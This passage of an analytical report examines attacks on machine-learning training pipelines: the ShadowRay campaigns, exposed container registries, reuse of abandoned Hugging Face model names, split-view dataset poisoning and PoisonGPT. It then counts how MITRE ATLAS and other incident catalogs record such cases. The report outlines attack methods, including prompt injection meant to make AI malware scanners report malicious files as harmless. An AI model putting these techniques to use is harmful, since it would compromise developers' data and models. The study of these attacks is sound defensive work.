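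That argument is weaker because the safe setup was not the easy one. According to Oligo Security, Ray's control panel listened on every network connection a machine had, and even the official guide for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters, encouraged people to expose it. Industry experts who spoke to Oligo had not heard of the Jobs API. Anyscale also acknowledged that it had put off adding authorization because this would be complicated and might break existing programs. Its plan to add authorization is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing was missing.

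The "disputed" label mattered because security teams depend on automated scanners, many of which skip any CVE marked that way. A team could therefore run a scan, see no warning about Ray and leave its cluster open. Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database did not list the flaw when Oligo Security looked in 2024. OSV now lists it as *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), with a severity of 9.8 out of 10, and still marks it as disputed.

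An incident catalog can record an attack without settling this dispute. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents reported in the news. Its *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) acknowledges Anyscale's objection but classifies the event as an AI incident because researchers had confirmed exploitation and harm. This seems right, because the attackers got in regardless of whether Anyscale or its users should have prevented it.

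Anyscale later let users require a token, a secret string that a program must present before Ray will accept its job. This option is available from version 2.52.0, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*. It is off by default. The security company VulnCheck issued a new identifier for that default, then withdrew it in December 2025 at MITRE's request. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) explains that the default was not a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's security model and that the new identifier conflicted with the old one.

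MITRE lists attacks through Ray's open interface as an Incident in ATLAS, while in its CVE role it asked for the withdrawal of an identifier that treated leaving the interface open by default as a flaw. The decisions are compatible because ATLAS records attacks and CVE records flaws. But they mean that a vendor's documentation can determine whether a weakness appears in a vulnerability database, and a threat model built only from CVE records would reflect the vendor's view of what users should have done.

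### The second Ray campaign

By November 2025 a different group was exploiting the same opening. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) traces the group's activity back to perhaps September 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz are researchers at Oligo Security, so most of what is public about both campaigns comes from one company.

The new attackers were more ambitious. After entering a cluster, they got a list of its working nodes from Ray and used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on each one. Ray is built to distribute programs, so they did not need to break into each machine separately. Their software counted the available processors and used about 60 percent of them, to let the owner's work continue and avoid suspicion. It gave cryptocurrency miners the names of ordinary system processes, hid the load on graphics processors from Ray's control panel and shut down rival gangs' miners. It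 also used infected clusters to search for other open ones, so the campaign spread like a worm.

GitLab, a code-hosting site, removed the attackers' account on November 5. By November 10 they had moved to GitHub, another code-hosting site, and when GitHub blocked them a week later, they had a new account within two hours. Infected machines fetched updates every 15 minutes, so a change to the attackers' code could reach all of them quickly.

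Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 200,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. The count includes exposed servers whether or not anyone had attacked them, and some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. One compromised cluster would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent. Another server was connected to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets, apparently several years of a company's work.

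That archive is the clearest link between the Ray attacks and a training pipeline, because it put data, code and models within an intruder's reach. Lumelsky and Elbaz do not show that anyone copied it, but they report that the attackers took credentials for a production database and that criminal groups competing for processors often stopped the owners' legitimate work. A firm in the middle of a training run could lose days of computation this way, without any change to the model's parameters.

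ATLAS has no case study of this second campaign. MITRE revised its ShadowRay entry in July 2026, but the entry still describes only the events Oligo Security reported in 2024. A count of ATLAS Incidents therefore includes only one of the two campaigns, although different attackers ran them.

### Two routes without an attacker

Researchers have shown other ways into a pipeline that no attacker in ATLAS is known to have used. Researchers at Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 private container registries open to the internet. Companies use these registries to store container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, often including a model. Anyone could write to about 70 percent of the exposed registries as well as read them.

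The researchers downloaded several terabytes of data, including more than 20,000 container images, and found 1,453 different models inside. Some of the models recognized faces or identity documents. According to MITRE ATLAS, an attacker with this access could then have edited a model's parameters and uploaded the altered image under its original name and version tag. A company's automated release system would have fetched it as if it were the original. The researchers gained full access to the models but did not carry out these later steps.

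Trend Micro describes the case study, AML.CS0028, as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack". MITRE labels it an Exercise, which is more accurate because nobody replaces an image in the listed steps. "Data poisoning" is also the wrong term, because the attacker in the scenario edits a finished model, not its training data. The exposure was real, and an attacker could have copied every model that the researchers copied. It is less clear how many models an attacker could have replaced, since some of the 1,453 models may have been in registries that gave strangers read-only access.

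The other route depends on abandoned names. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account and a title, so a program might request "greenlab/leafnet" (an invented example). If greenlab deletes its account, the name becomes available again. An attacker can register it, upload a malicious model called leafnet and wait for programs that still use the old address to download it.

Transferring a model to a new owner creates a subtler version of the problem. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so existing programs keep working and their developers have no reason to update them. If the original owner later deletes their account, an attacker who claims its name can create a model at the old address, and requests will go to that model instead of being redirected.

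Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services whose model catalogs draw on Hugging Face. The researchers claimed abandoned names, uploaded models containing reverse shells and gained control of the environments where the services ran them. They also found reusable names in open-source code, documentation and example notebooks, so a developer who had never visited Hugging Face could still be at risk.

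Unit 42 went further than Trend Micro because its malicious models ran. It reached environments for running models, not training them, but a training program that downloads a base model by name would have the same weakness. The defense is to pin the model, which means requesting one exact version instead of whatever is currently at the address. MITRE also records this case, AML.CS0065, as an Exercise, and cites no instance of a criminal claiming an abandoned model name.

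## What share of ATLAS case studies involve training data, code or storage?

In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, 14 of the 68 case studies (about 21 percent) describe someone reaching part of a training pipeline. Thirteen of those (19 percent of all 68) involve training data, code or storage. In the other, ShadowRay, the attackers are known to have reached only the computers.

The identifiers have no gaps, so the total is 68. For anyone repeating the count, MITRE's version number, 2026.07, identifies the release more reliably than the collection's "modified" date, May 27, 2026, because MITRE changed several entries after that date.

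### Coding rules

The count applies the earlier definition of a pipeline attack to demonstrations as well as attacks. Four more rules settle most of the borderline cases:

1. The actor must have reached the part in question. It isn't enough for MITRE to describe what an adversary "could" have done next.
2. Uploading to a public registry counts, because developers build on what they download from it. A model registry is storage, while a package index supplies code.
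3. The pipeline ends at deployment. Changes to a model inside a finished app don't count, and neither do changes to a chatbot's memory or to the documents it looks up when answering.
4. One entry can involve several parts.

The coding uses the name and description of every entry and, for AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0050, the procedure steps as well.

| Identifier | Case study | Label | Part reached | Did a trained model change? |
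|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0002 | VirusTotal poisoning | Incident | Data | Unknown |
| AML.CS0006 | Clearview AI | Incident | Code, storage | No evidence |
| AML.CS0009 | Tay | Incident | Data | Yes |
| AML.CS0010 | Microsoft Azure red team | Exercise | Data, storage | No |
| AML.CS0015 | PyTorch nightly build | Incident | Code | No evidence |
| AML.CS0018 | Google Colab notebook | Exercise | Code, storage | No |
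| AML.CS0019 | PoisonGPT | Exercise | Storage | Yes |
| AML.CS0022 | Packages invented by ChatGPT | Exercise | Code | No |
| AML.CS0023 | ShadowRay | Incident | Computers only | No evidence |
| AML.CS0025 | Split-view data poisoning | Exercise | Data | No |
| AML.CS0027 | Organization confusion | Exercise | Storage | Yes |
| AML.CS0028 | Exposed container registries | Exercise | Storage | No |
| AML.CS0031 | Malicious models on Hugging Face | Incident | Storage | No evidence |
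| AML.CS0065 | Reused model names | Exercise | Storage | No |

Eight of the 13 entries involve storage, four involve data and four involve code. Three entries are counted twice because they involve two parts each.

Several Exercises show attack routes that don't appear in any Incident. In one, Microsoft's red team logged in to an internal network with a valid account, found a model file and its training data, and copied both. This is the only one of the 14 entries that starts with an ordinary login to the victim's network, although a stolen password is probably one of the easiest ways to reach a dataset.

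The split-view attack works because many large datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses rather than as files. Researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other institutions bought expired domains that appeared on such lists, which gave them control over what later users would download from those addresses. They found that enough domains were for sale to poison ten popular datasets. MITRE reports that an attack can succeed by poisoning as little as 0.01 percent of the data. The researchers used their domains only to count download requests, so they did not poison any models.

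In the organization-confusion case, a researcher opened a Hugging Face account under a company's name. Employees mistook it for the official account, asked to join it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and replace.

The Colab entry concerns Google's service for running notebooks, which are documents that contain code. If someone opens a malicious notebook and grants it access to their Google Drive, the code can search the Drive for model checkpoints and send them elsewhere.

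The last of these routes begins when a chatbot recommends a package that does not exist. Researchers asked ChatGPT how to upload a model to Hugging Face, and it recommended installing huggingface-cli, which was not on PyPI. They registered the name, uploaded an empty package and recorded more than 30,000 downloads.

### The shares

| Group | Entries | Reached a pipeline | A trained model changed |
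|---|---|---|---|
| All case studies | 68 | 14 (21%) | 3 (4%) |
| Exercises | 50 | 8 (16%) | 2 (4%) |
| Incidents | 18 | 6 (33%) | 1 (6%) |
| Incidents with a hostile actor | 17 | 5 (29%) | 1 (6%) |

The last row excludes Clearview AI, where the intruder was a security researcher, and counts unidentified actors as hostile. Without ShadowRay, the shares for data, code and storage alone would be 28 percent of Incidents and 24 percent of Incidents with a hostile actor.

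Much of the gap between Incidents and Exercises comes from the popularity of prompt injection as a research subject, so it does not mean that criminals prefer training pipelines and researchers neglect them. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model reads, and the model follows them. The phrase appears in the names or descriptions of 21 case studies, 20 of them Exercises, and none of the attacks in those 21 reached a training pipeline. Without them, the share of case studies in which an attack did so would be 35 percent for Incidents and 27 percent for Exercises. There are also so few Incidents that a single one changes their share by more than five percentage points.

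Evidence of a changed model is much rarer than evidence of access. A model counts as changed if its parameters or learned behavior changed, so malware attached to a model file does not qualify. Tay is the only Incident that qualifies, and how the model changed is uncertain. PoisonGPT also qualifies, because researchers edited the model's parameters. The edited model's accuracy on a benchmark of toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent, so a buyer who relied on that benchmark would not have noticed the edit. The organization-confusion researcher also edited false facts into a copy of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta.

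### How much the rules matter

A stricter rule would count only cases in which the actor reached a pipeline that someone else was running. It would exclude the Colab demonstration, PoisonGPT and the malicious Hugging Face models, because no identified developer downloaded them. It would also exclude the reused model names, because they led to services for running finished models. Ten entries, or 15 percent, would remain.

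A looser rule could include any tampered component that an AI product takes from an outside supplier. That would add seven entries:

- AML.CS0013, in which researchers put backdoors into models they had extracted from Android apps
- AML.CS0041, on hidden instructions in the configuration files of coding assistants
- AML.CS0047, the Amazon Q extension
- AML.CS0049, a poisoned add-on for ClawdBot, the AI agent now called OpenClaw
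- AML.CS0053, a false connector for the email service Postmark, which secretly copied its users' emails to an attacker
- AML.CS0054, a tool whose description contains malicious instructions for the agent that uses it
- AML.CS0064, on tampered templates packaged with language models

Under the looser rule, the total would be 21 entries, or 31 percent. That rule suits a company that mainly buys AI products, but it is too broad for one that trains models, because an email connector has no particular link to training.

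A program can search the file for Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) and AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010 and its sub-techniques), but the results differ from those of the coding rules. Among the first 51 case studies, the search finds 15 entries and the coding rules find 13, with 11 entries on both lists. The search adds the Android apps, the coding-assistant files, Amazon Q and the ClawdBot add-on, none of which concerns training. It misses Clearview AI and the Azure red team because MITRE encoded both with techniques for ordinary intrusions, such as opening an account, using a valid login and collecting files.

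The two missing entries matter more than the similar totals. In both, someone got into private storage and found an AI developer's material, the kind of intrusion a company that trains models most needs to know about. An analyst who searched only for AI-specific techniques would conclude that the first 51 entries included no such intrusions.

### The share fell by half in ten months

MITRE numbers its case studies in the order it adds them, so the totals in its release notes are enough to identify the case studies in each earlier release and apply the same coding to them.

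| Release | Case studies | Reached a pipeline | Incidents | Incidents that reached a pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 15 | 4 (27%) | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| September 2025 | 33 | 13 (39%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| July 2026 | 68 | 14 (21%) | 18 | 6 (33%) |

These figures use the July 2026 text and labels throughout, so they would be slightly off if MITRE had relabeled an old entry.

Of the 35 case studies that MITRE added after September 2025, only the one on reused model names describes an attack that reached a pipeline, and none of the eight new Incidents do. Fifteen of the 35 mention prompt injection by name. MITRE was also adding techniques for attacking AI agents to ATLAS. By October 2025, these included stealing passwords from an agent's configuration, finding out which tools an agent can use, and sending data out through those tools.

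The share therefore fell because of the case studies MITRE added, and the drop is not evidence that attacks on pipelines became rarer. The second campaign against Ray clusters was under way during those ten months, but ATLAS has no entry for it. The September 2025 figure is nearly twice the current one, so quoting it today would overstate the share, although both figures are correct for their releases.

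### Doubtful labels

Whether MITRE labels a case study an Incident or an Exercise does not affect the overall share of 21 percent, but it strongly affects the share among Incidents.

Clearview AI is the clearest anomaly, because MITRE labels it an Incident even though the actor was a researcher. In at least three other entries, researchers got into strangers' private systems or files, and MITRE labels all three Exercises. Trend Micro's researchers copied several terabytes from companies' container registries. The researcher in the organization-confusion entry had full control over models that a company's employees believed were private. Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of ClawdBot control panels on the open internet, read other people's passwords and got the agent to run commands, with full administrator rights in at least one case. It is hard to see what principle separates Clearview AI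 from these three.

Some Exercises had real consequences for people who had not agreed to take part. O'Reilly also published the poisoned ClawdBot add-on and used a script to inflate its download count so that it would look popular. Within eight hours, 16 users had downloaded and run it. The add-on only contacted O'Reilly's server and warned the user, but it could have stolen the user's code or passwords. In another Exercise, a man got MathGPT, a public website that answers math questions, to reveal its secret key for OpenAI's service and then to run a calculation that never ended. The site stopped responding until its server restarted. MITRE calls this case an "incident" in its description.

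Conversely, some Incidents did little or no harm. Skynet, malware that someone uploaded to VirusTotal, contained a prompt injection meant to make AI-based scanners report it as harmless. The injection failed against every model that the security company Check Point tried. The malware was also unfinished, and displayed the files it collected instead of sending them.

The Amazon Q code never ran either, because of its syntax error. MITRE includes Amazon's explanation in the description, but the steps describe the agent deleting files and cloud resources, so an analyst who used only the steps would record destruction that did not happen. The entry on ProKYC, a tool criminals can buy to fool identity checks with fake video, has a similar problem. MITRE introduces the steps as what a criminal "could" do, then describes them in the past tense.

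The following table shows how the share would change if MITRE applied different rules.

| Rule | Incidents | Reached a pipeline | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's own labels | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| Leave out Clearview AI, whose actor was a researcher | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| Also leave out PyTorch and VirusTotal, where a hostile motive is disputed or unknown | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Keep MITRE's labels but leave out Skynet and Amazon Q, which failed | 16 | 6 | 38% |
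| Keep MITRE's labels and add six Exercises that affected outsiders | 24 | 9 | 38% |

The six Exercises in the last row are O'Reilly's two exercises, MathGPT, the container registries, organization confusion and the packages invented by ChatGPT. A range of 20 to 38 percent is wide for a catalog of this size, so for most purposes it is better to name the cases than to quote a percentage, and to say whether the actor was hostile and whether the attack worked.

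### Which cases support the maturity grades?

The case studies that use a technique are evidence for its maturity grade. The last column below gives the highest grade that those among the first 51 would justify under MITRE's definitions. MITRE may have assigned a different grade.

| Technique | Incidents | Exercises | Highest grade justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | Tay, VirusTotal | Split-view poisoning | Realized |
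| Supply chain compromise through software (AML.T0010.001) | PyTorch, Amazon Q | Colab, invented packages, coding-assistant files | Realized |
| Supply chain compromise through data (AML.T0010.002) | Tay, VirusTotal | None | Realized |
| Supply chain compromise through models (AML.T0010.003) | ShadowRay | Android apps, PoisonGPT, organization confusion | Demonstrated |
| Supply chain compromise through container images (AML.T0010.004) | None | Exposed registries | Demonstrated at most |
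| Editing a model's parameters (AML.T0018.000) | None | PoisonGPT, organization confusion, exposed registries | Demonstrated |

The Realized grade for Poison Training Data is justified, but the evidence for it is thin. The VirusTotal case is too uncertain to support the grade alone, so the grade depends on Tay, which learned directly from its users. Few developers now train models that way. They are more likely to face false material in a large dataset gathered from the web, and the only evidence for that threat is the split-view Exercise. A firm that collects leaf photographs would be wrong to take "Realized" to mean that attackers have poisoned datasets like its own.

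The only Incident that MITRE encoded with the sub-technique for tampered models is ShadowRay, where the attackers could have replaced a company's models but are not known to have done so. An unknown actor did upload malicious models to Hugging Face, but MITRE encoded that step with the general technique, AML.T0010. Changing that one encoding would give the sub-technique a case in which the attack is known to have happened.

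No Incident among these 51 case studies involves an attacker editing a model's parameters. Researchers have edited parameters and found the changes easy to hide, so the label "Demonstrated" is fair, but the technique should not be listed in a threat model as an attack with a known history.

### An earlier count

*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) is the best-known bulk analysis of ATLAS case studies, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It covers what it calls 89 real-world attack scenarios, the figure that Krawczyk and colleagues cite. However, its listed sources add up to 88, with 15 scenarios from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from the research literature. The difference changes any percentage by about one point at most, but it means that nobody can reconstruct the sample from the published totals alone.

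The researchers asked which techniques attackers use, how attacks typically begin, which stages of a model's life they affect, and whether the other sources contained threats that ATLAS lacked. They matched each scenario to tactics and techniques, then to stages and types of model. They found that attackers most often targeted testing, inference (the use of a finished model), training and data collection. Convolutional neural networks, then the standard design for recognizing images, were among the most frequent targets.

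The finding on stages can't be compared directly with the 21 percent above, because those four stages cover most of a model's life and span both training and deployment. The paper's division of what attackers might want would not help much either, because it groups datasets, models, source code and libraries at the "data" level and puts storage at a separate level.

"Real-world" is also a loose description of the sample. Eleven of the first 15 ATLAS case studies are Exercises, including tests that Microsoft, MITRE and Palo Alto Networks ran on their own products or on commercial services. Only four, including Clearview AI, are Incidents. More than two-thirds of the scenarios came from the AI Incident Database, so the overall results reflect that collection more than ATLAS.

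In the same study, Tidjon and Khomh also searched 854 machine learning software repositories for vulnerabilities, 845 from GitHub and nine from a database of security advisories for Python packages. TensorFlow (which trains models), OpenCV (which processes images) and Notebook (which runs code notebooks) stood out for their vulnerabilities. The most frequent flaws let an attacker crash a program or write past the end of its memory. Pickle was among the dependencies that caused the most severe problems. Almost three years after the study, someone used the Pickle format to hide malware in two models on Hugging Face.

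These are counts of flaws, so they cannot show how often anyone attacked the software. But they cover the packages that training code depends on far more thoroughly than ATLAS did at the time, when none of its 15 case studies involved a compromised software package.

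## What do the AI Incident Database, AVID and other incident lists add?

The AI Incident Database is many times larger than ATLAS, and Tidjon and Khomh took four times as many scenarios from it as from ATLAS. But it contains little about training pipelines, because its editors look for harm that AI systems helped to cause, and most pipeline attacks harm the AI system itself. AVID covers flaws as well as events, but at least one of its entries was copied from ATLAS.

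### How an event enters the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database opened in November 2020, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Members of the public and specialists submit published documents, such as news articles, court filings and company disclosures. An editor stores each document as a report, then attaches it to an existing incident or creates a new one. Each incident record consists of a summary of about 500 characters and fields for the date, the system, its developer, its user and whoever suffered the harm.

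Atherton and McGregor give editors five tests for an incident: there must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, some harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial, political or environmental, among other kinds, and it need not be severe. For example, a court filing with invented citations can qualify even if the lawyers later correct it, but a chatbot outage that only annoys users does not, even if it affects thousands of them.

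Near harm means that only something outside the system prevented the damage. Atherton and McGregor contrast a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts its power, which qualifies, with one that detects its own fault and shuts down, which usually doesn't. Suppose an intruder switches labels in the leaf firm's storage, and the finished model classifies a blighted field as healthy. If a neighbor recognizes the blight in time to save the crop, that is probably near harm. If the firm's own software detects the altered labels before training starts, the attack probably won't get an entry. The database can therefore omit attacks that a company's own defenses stop.

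The causal test excludes even more, including the plain theft of a dataset. Incident 1680, which was on the AI Incident Database's front page in September 2026, passes it. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline, an AI coding assistant, on a public package index. It contained an extra script that installed OpenClaw on users' machines, and Cline's developers took about eight hours to release a replacement. The attacker had reportedly obtained the publishing credentials by exploiting an AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports, and without that agent the attack would not have happened in the same way.

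Victims of the PyTorch compromise also installed a package that its supposed publisher had not released. But no AI system helped the attacker, and pip would have installed a fake spreadsheet package in the same way. The PyTorch case would probably not qualify under the current rules, although it was the only one of the two attacks that compromised software for training models.

The Cline case also went from a demonstration to an attack. The researcher who discovered the flaw had tested it only on a copy of Cline's code repository. That test alone would not normally have qualified for the database, but someone else found it and used it against Cline itself. The database added the researcher's account in September, almost seven months after the false package appeared.

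Editors also decide how many incidents to record for a series of events. A later lawsuit or official inquiry is recorded under the original incident. A coordinated campaign can be a single incident, but an event within it can also have its own entry if it has a separate date, victim or consequence that researchers might want to look up. The same attack on hundreds of Ray clusters could therefore be recorded as one incident or several.

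### How many entries concern a training pipeline?

The AI Incident Database had just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a March 2026 figure of 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports, which is already out of date. Incident ID numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), and the database's *Chatbot developers* page lists an Incident 1783. These ID numbers slightly overstate the total if editors have merged duplicates, because each merger retires a number.

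No one appears to have published a count of pipeline attacks among these incidents. The database has optional fields for classifying incidents by technical cause and type of harm, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors fill them in inconsistently. The most complete classification is by Simon Mylius, who used a language model to sort the incidents into categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published descriptions of AI risks.

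The AI Incident Database displays his results for 988 incidents. Of these, 76 (8 percent) fall under "Privacy & Security", which covers both leaks of personal information and attacks on AI systems and the tools used to develop them. The page gives counts only for the five largest subcategories, which don't include attacks on AI systems. The number of such attacks is therefore between zero and 76, assuming that each incident has one category.

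The classifier also labeled 22 incidents (2 percent) as arising before deployment and 958 as arising afterward. A later version, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, covers about 1,200 incidents and gives the same 2 percent. The share of pipeline attacks could be higher or lower than this, because the "pre-deployment" label includes mistakes, such as coding errors, and can miss an attack on training data if the harm appeared after release. Tay was already in public use when people corrupted its training data, so a classifier could reasonably label the case "post-deployment".

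The "cyberattacks" category in the MIT AI Risk Repository also has a misleading name. It covers attacks that people carry out with the help of AI, while attacks on AI systems belong under "Privacy & Security". The repository reports that very few incidents involving malicious actors are cyberattacks and that most are frauds and scams, but the small number of cyberattacks is not evidence of how often people attack training pipelines.

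According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is good enough for broad trends, but a few errors can considerably change the size of a category with only 22 members.

Searching the incident titles is a crude alternative. Atherton lists 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. None of the first 122 titles, which cover Incidents 1471 to 1592, describes an attack on training data, training code or model storage. Nine of the 122 belong to a group that Atherton calls agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse:

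- In three, people manipulated a deployed AI system or tried to. One involved hidden instructions in a Brazilian court petition, another a Meta support bot that let attackers take over Instagram accounts, and the last a trading bot that gave away $200,000 in tokens.
- In three, criminals used AI as a tool for phishing, ransomware or breaking into a cloud account.
- In three, an AI system gave bad advice, misbehaved or contributed to a faulty security report.

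Incident titles describe the harm but usually leave out how the attacker got in. For example, the cloud account in Incident 1586 might have held training data, but a search of titles would not show that. A count based on the full reports would be better, but reading thousands of them would take a long time.

The results also depend on what the editors have been researching. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backward through the local press. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. If an editor spent a month reading security companies' blogs, the number of recorded attacks on AI developers might rise too, provided the cases passed the causal test.

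Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) assembled 93 threats in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, of which 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. The earlier study by Tidjon and Khomh, who also worked on this one, had taken 60 scenarios from the database. The drop from 60 to 12, even though the database had more than 1,200 incidents in 2025, suggests that few of its entries are useful for studying attacks on machine learning.

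But 12 is not a count of attacks on AI systems, let alone on pipelines. The study's labels also need checking. It describes the 26 ATLAS threats as real-world incidents, although only ten of ATLAS's 33 case studies were classed as Incidents in September 2025. It also gives GPT-2 as an example of a convolutional neural network, but GPT-2 is a transformer.

Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks, 35.2 percent of them on data, and attribute the attacks to a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset". These cannot be ATLAS case studies, because ATLAS had only 68 even in July 2026. Without knowing what the 500 records are, we can't treat 35.2 percent as the share of ATLAS attacks that involve data.

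### AVID's vulnerabilities and reports

AVID describes itself as an extension of the National Vulnerability Database, ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, and as a bridge between them. It also covers unintentional failures, which ATLAS leaves out.

AVID has two kinds of records, vulnerabilities and reports. A vulnerability is a general way in which an AI system fails, and a report documents one example of it. In AVID's own illustration, the vulnerability is gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased, and two reports measure that bias in different contexts, with different data and metrics.

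AVID's *Base Classes* also grades reports by how much quantitative evidence they contain. The lowest grade, "issue", relies on a qualitative judgment of one or a few examples. Both "issue" and "report" have other meanings in the AI Incident Database, so merging the two databases by column name would mix unrelated data.

AVID also classifies each record by risk domain and lifecycle stage. The risk domain is security, ethics or performance, and a record can have more than one. The security domain has categories for data poisoning, supply chain compromise and model theft, all of which can involve a training pipeline. The lifecycle stage shows where in a project the problem matters. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* numbers six stages from L01 to L06, following a standard description of data-mining projects. A team works out what the project is for (business understanding), explores the data, prepares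 it, builds the model, evaluates it and deploys it.

Krawczyk and colleagues write that AVID focuses on development and does not currently cover deployment. This can't be right, because the example they reproduce has only the "Deployment" tag. It is the language model that rated a neutral sentence differently depending on which country the sentence named.

They counted 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports on AVID's website, and concluded that the project was promising but needed more contributors. Majumdar later announced 277 new reports in a single release, in *What's New in AVID*. Many restate CVE records, including those for OpenClaw, or present the results of automated tests of language models. New tools can also import an ATLAS case study or draft a report from a web page. Imported records make AVID a more convenient collection, but they don't add new evidence.

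AVID has stopped adding vulnerabilities for now because researchers have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. There was also no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

The new AVID also has a narrower scope. It accepts only problems with general-purpose AI, such as language models, the tools for building them, and the agents and applications that use them. It would exclude a flaw in a program that trains only leaf-disease classifiers, even if the flaw were easy to exploit. AVID has kept its older records, so totals from before and after the change reflect different rules.

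### One attack, five lifecycle stages

AVID's *Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain* (2023), entry AVID-2023-V015, restates the ATLAS case study of the same name with some changes. AVID acknowledges the source by classing the entry as an "ATLAS Case Study".

| | ATLAS | AVID |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of record | Case study, labeled Incident | Vulnerability |
| Classification | Three techniques, one for each step | Security domain, "Software Compromise" |
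| Part of the pipeline | No field | Five stages, L02 to L06 |
| PyTorch's role | Target and reporter | Deployer |
| Sources | PyTorch's statement and BleepingComputer | The same two, plus the ATLAS entry |

Under AVID's own definitions, a single attack on particular people looks more like a report than a vulnerability. AVID also tagged the attack with every lifecycle stage except business understanding, presumably because developers use PyTorch throughout a project. The tags reasonably describe where the false package could have done damage, but they don't show that the attacker reached five parts of anyone's pipeline, since the package is known only to have copied files.

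Counting such tags exaggerates the importance of the pipeline. In a hypothetical set of ten entries, nine have only the "Deployment" tag, while the tenth, the PyTorch attack, has five tags, four of them for stages before deployment. A chart of these 14 tags would put 29 percent of the problems before deployment, although only one of the ten entries has any tag from those stages. An analyst could avoid this error by counting each entry once, but would still have to read the entry to find out what the attacker reached.

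### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

The OECD's monitor relies mostly on software, which takes news articles from Event Registry, a commercial service, and groups those that cover the same event. It then labels the event an incident or a hazard and gives a written reason marked as AI-generated. In 2025 the monitor was adding about 330 incident reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. By November 2026 the OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the highest number in the AI Incident Database.

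The difference comes partly from definitions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a hazard as an event or circumstance in which AI could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD labeled an article about the potential misuse of AI for espionage and disinformation a hazard, although no harm had occurred. The AI Incident Database would probably call that an issue, if it included it.

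The monitor can still help analysts find pipeline attacks, including attacks on AI infrastructure, once the press has covered them, as its entry on Ray shows. It is less likely to include an attack described only in a security company's technical blog. Analysts would also need to check each result, because the monitor's figures combine harmful events with warnings about the future and so can't serve as a count of attacks.

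AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works more like the AI Incident Database. People compile its entries from public sources, so it only covers events that someone has made public. It also includes controversies, so a dispute over how a company obtained its training data could qualify even if nobody broke into a system.

### Tay in three catalogs

ATLAS names Microsoft as the reporter of the Tay case. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 6 and groups published accounts of it under that number. If AVID copies the ATLAS case study as it copied the PyTorch one, its record will have the same references. A reader who finds Tay in all three places could easily think that three organizations had investigated it.

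Some of the facts have independent support. Tay posted in public, so journalists could see its abusive messages for themselves. But only Microsoft could examine how users' conversations with Tay had changed its training data or model. All three catalogs would therefore depend on Microsoft's account, and on what outsiders inferred from Tay's behavior, for the claim that this was a pipeline attack.

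Before combining catalogs, an analyst should therefore trace each entry's references back to the earliest source and merge entries that describe the same event. For the PyTorch compromise, this leaves one attack, with PyTorch's statement as the main source and BleepingComputer's analysis as a second account. Matching entries by title would work for that pair but miss many others, because AI Incident Database titles describe the harm, while ATLAS titles often describe the method. Copying between catalogs also makes it harder to use their overlap to estimate how many attacks are missing, because the usual method assumes the catalogs were compiled independently.

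## What does the huntr bug-bounty platform record?

huntr pays for reports of flaws in AI software and can issue CVE identifiers for them. It published 758 CVE records between 2023 and June 2026, according to *What is the @huntr_ai CNA?* Most of the information about training pipelines in these records comes from a program that huntr has closed.

### From open-source bounties to competitions

Adam Nygate founded the platform in 2020 as huntr.dev, which paid researchers to report flaws in any open-source software. Protect AI, which sold security products for machine learning, bought it in August 2023. Huntr.dev had more than 10,000 researchers at the time, and in 2022 it had been the world's fifth-largest issuer of CVE identifiers. Protect AI limited the bounties to AI software and moved the platform to huntr.com.

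Huntr said at the time that it would still pay for ordinary software flaws if they affected AI systems, but that its priority was flaws that let someone read or change a model or its training data. It might multiply the bounty for these by up to ten. These are much the same flaws that a study of training pipelines would look for.

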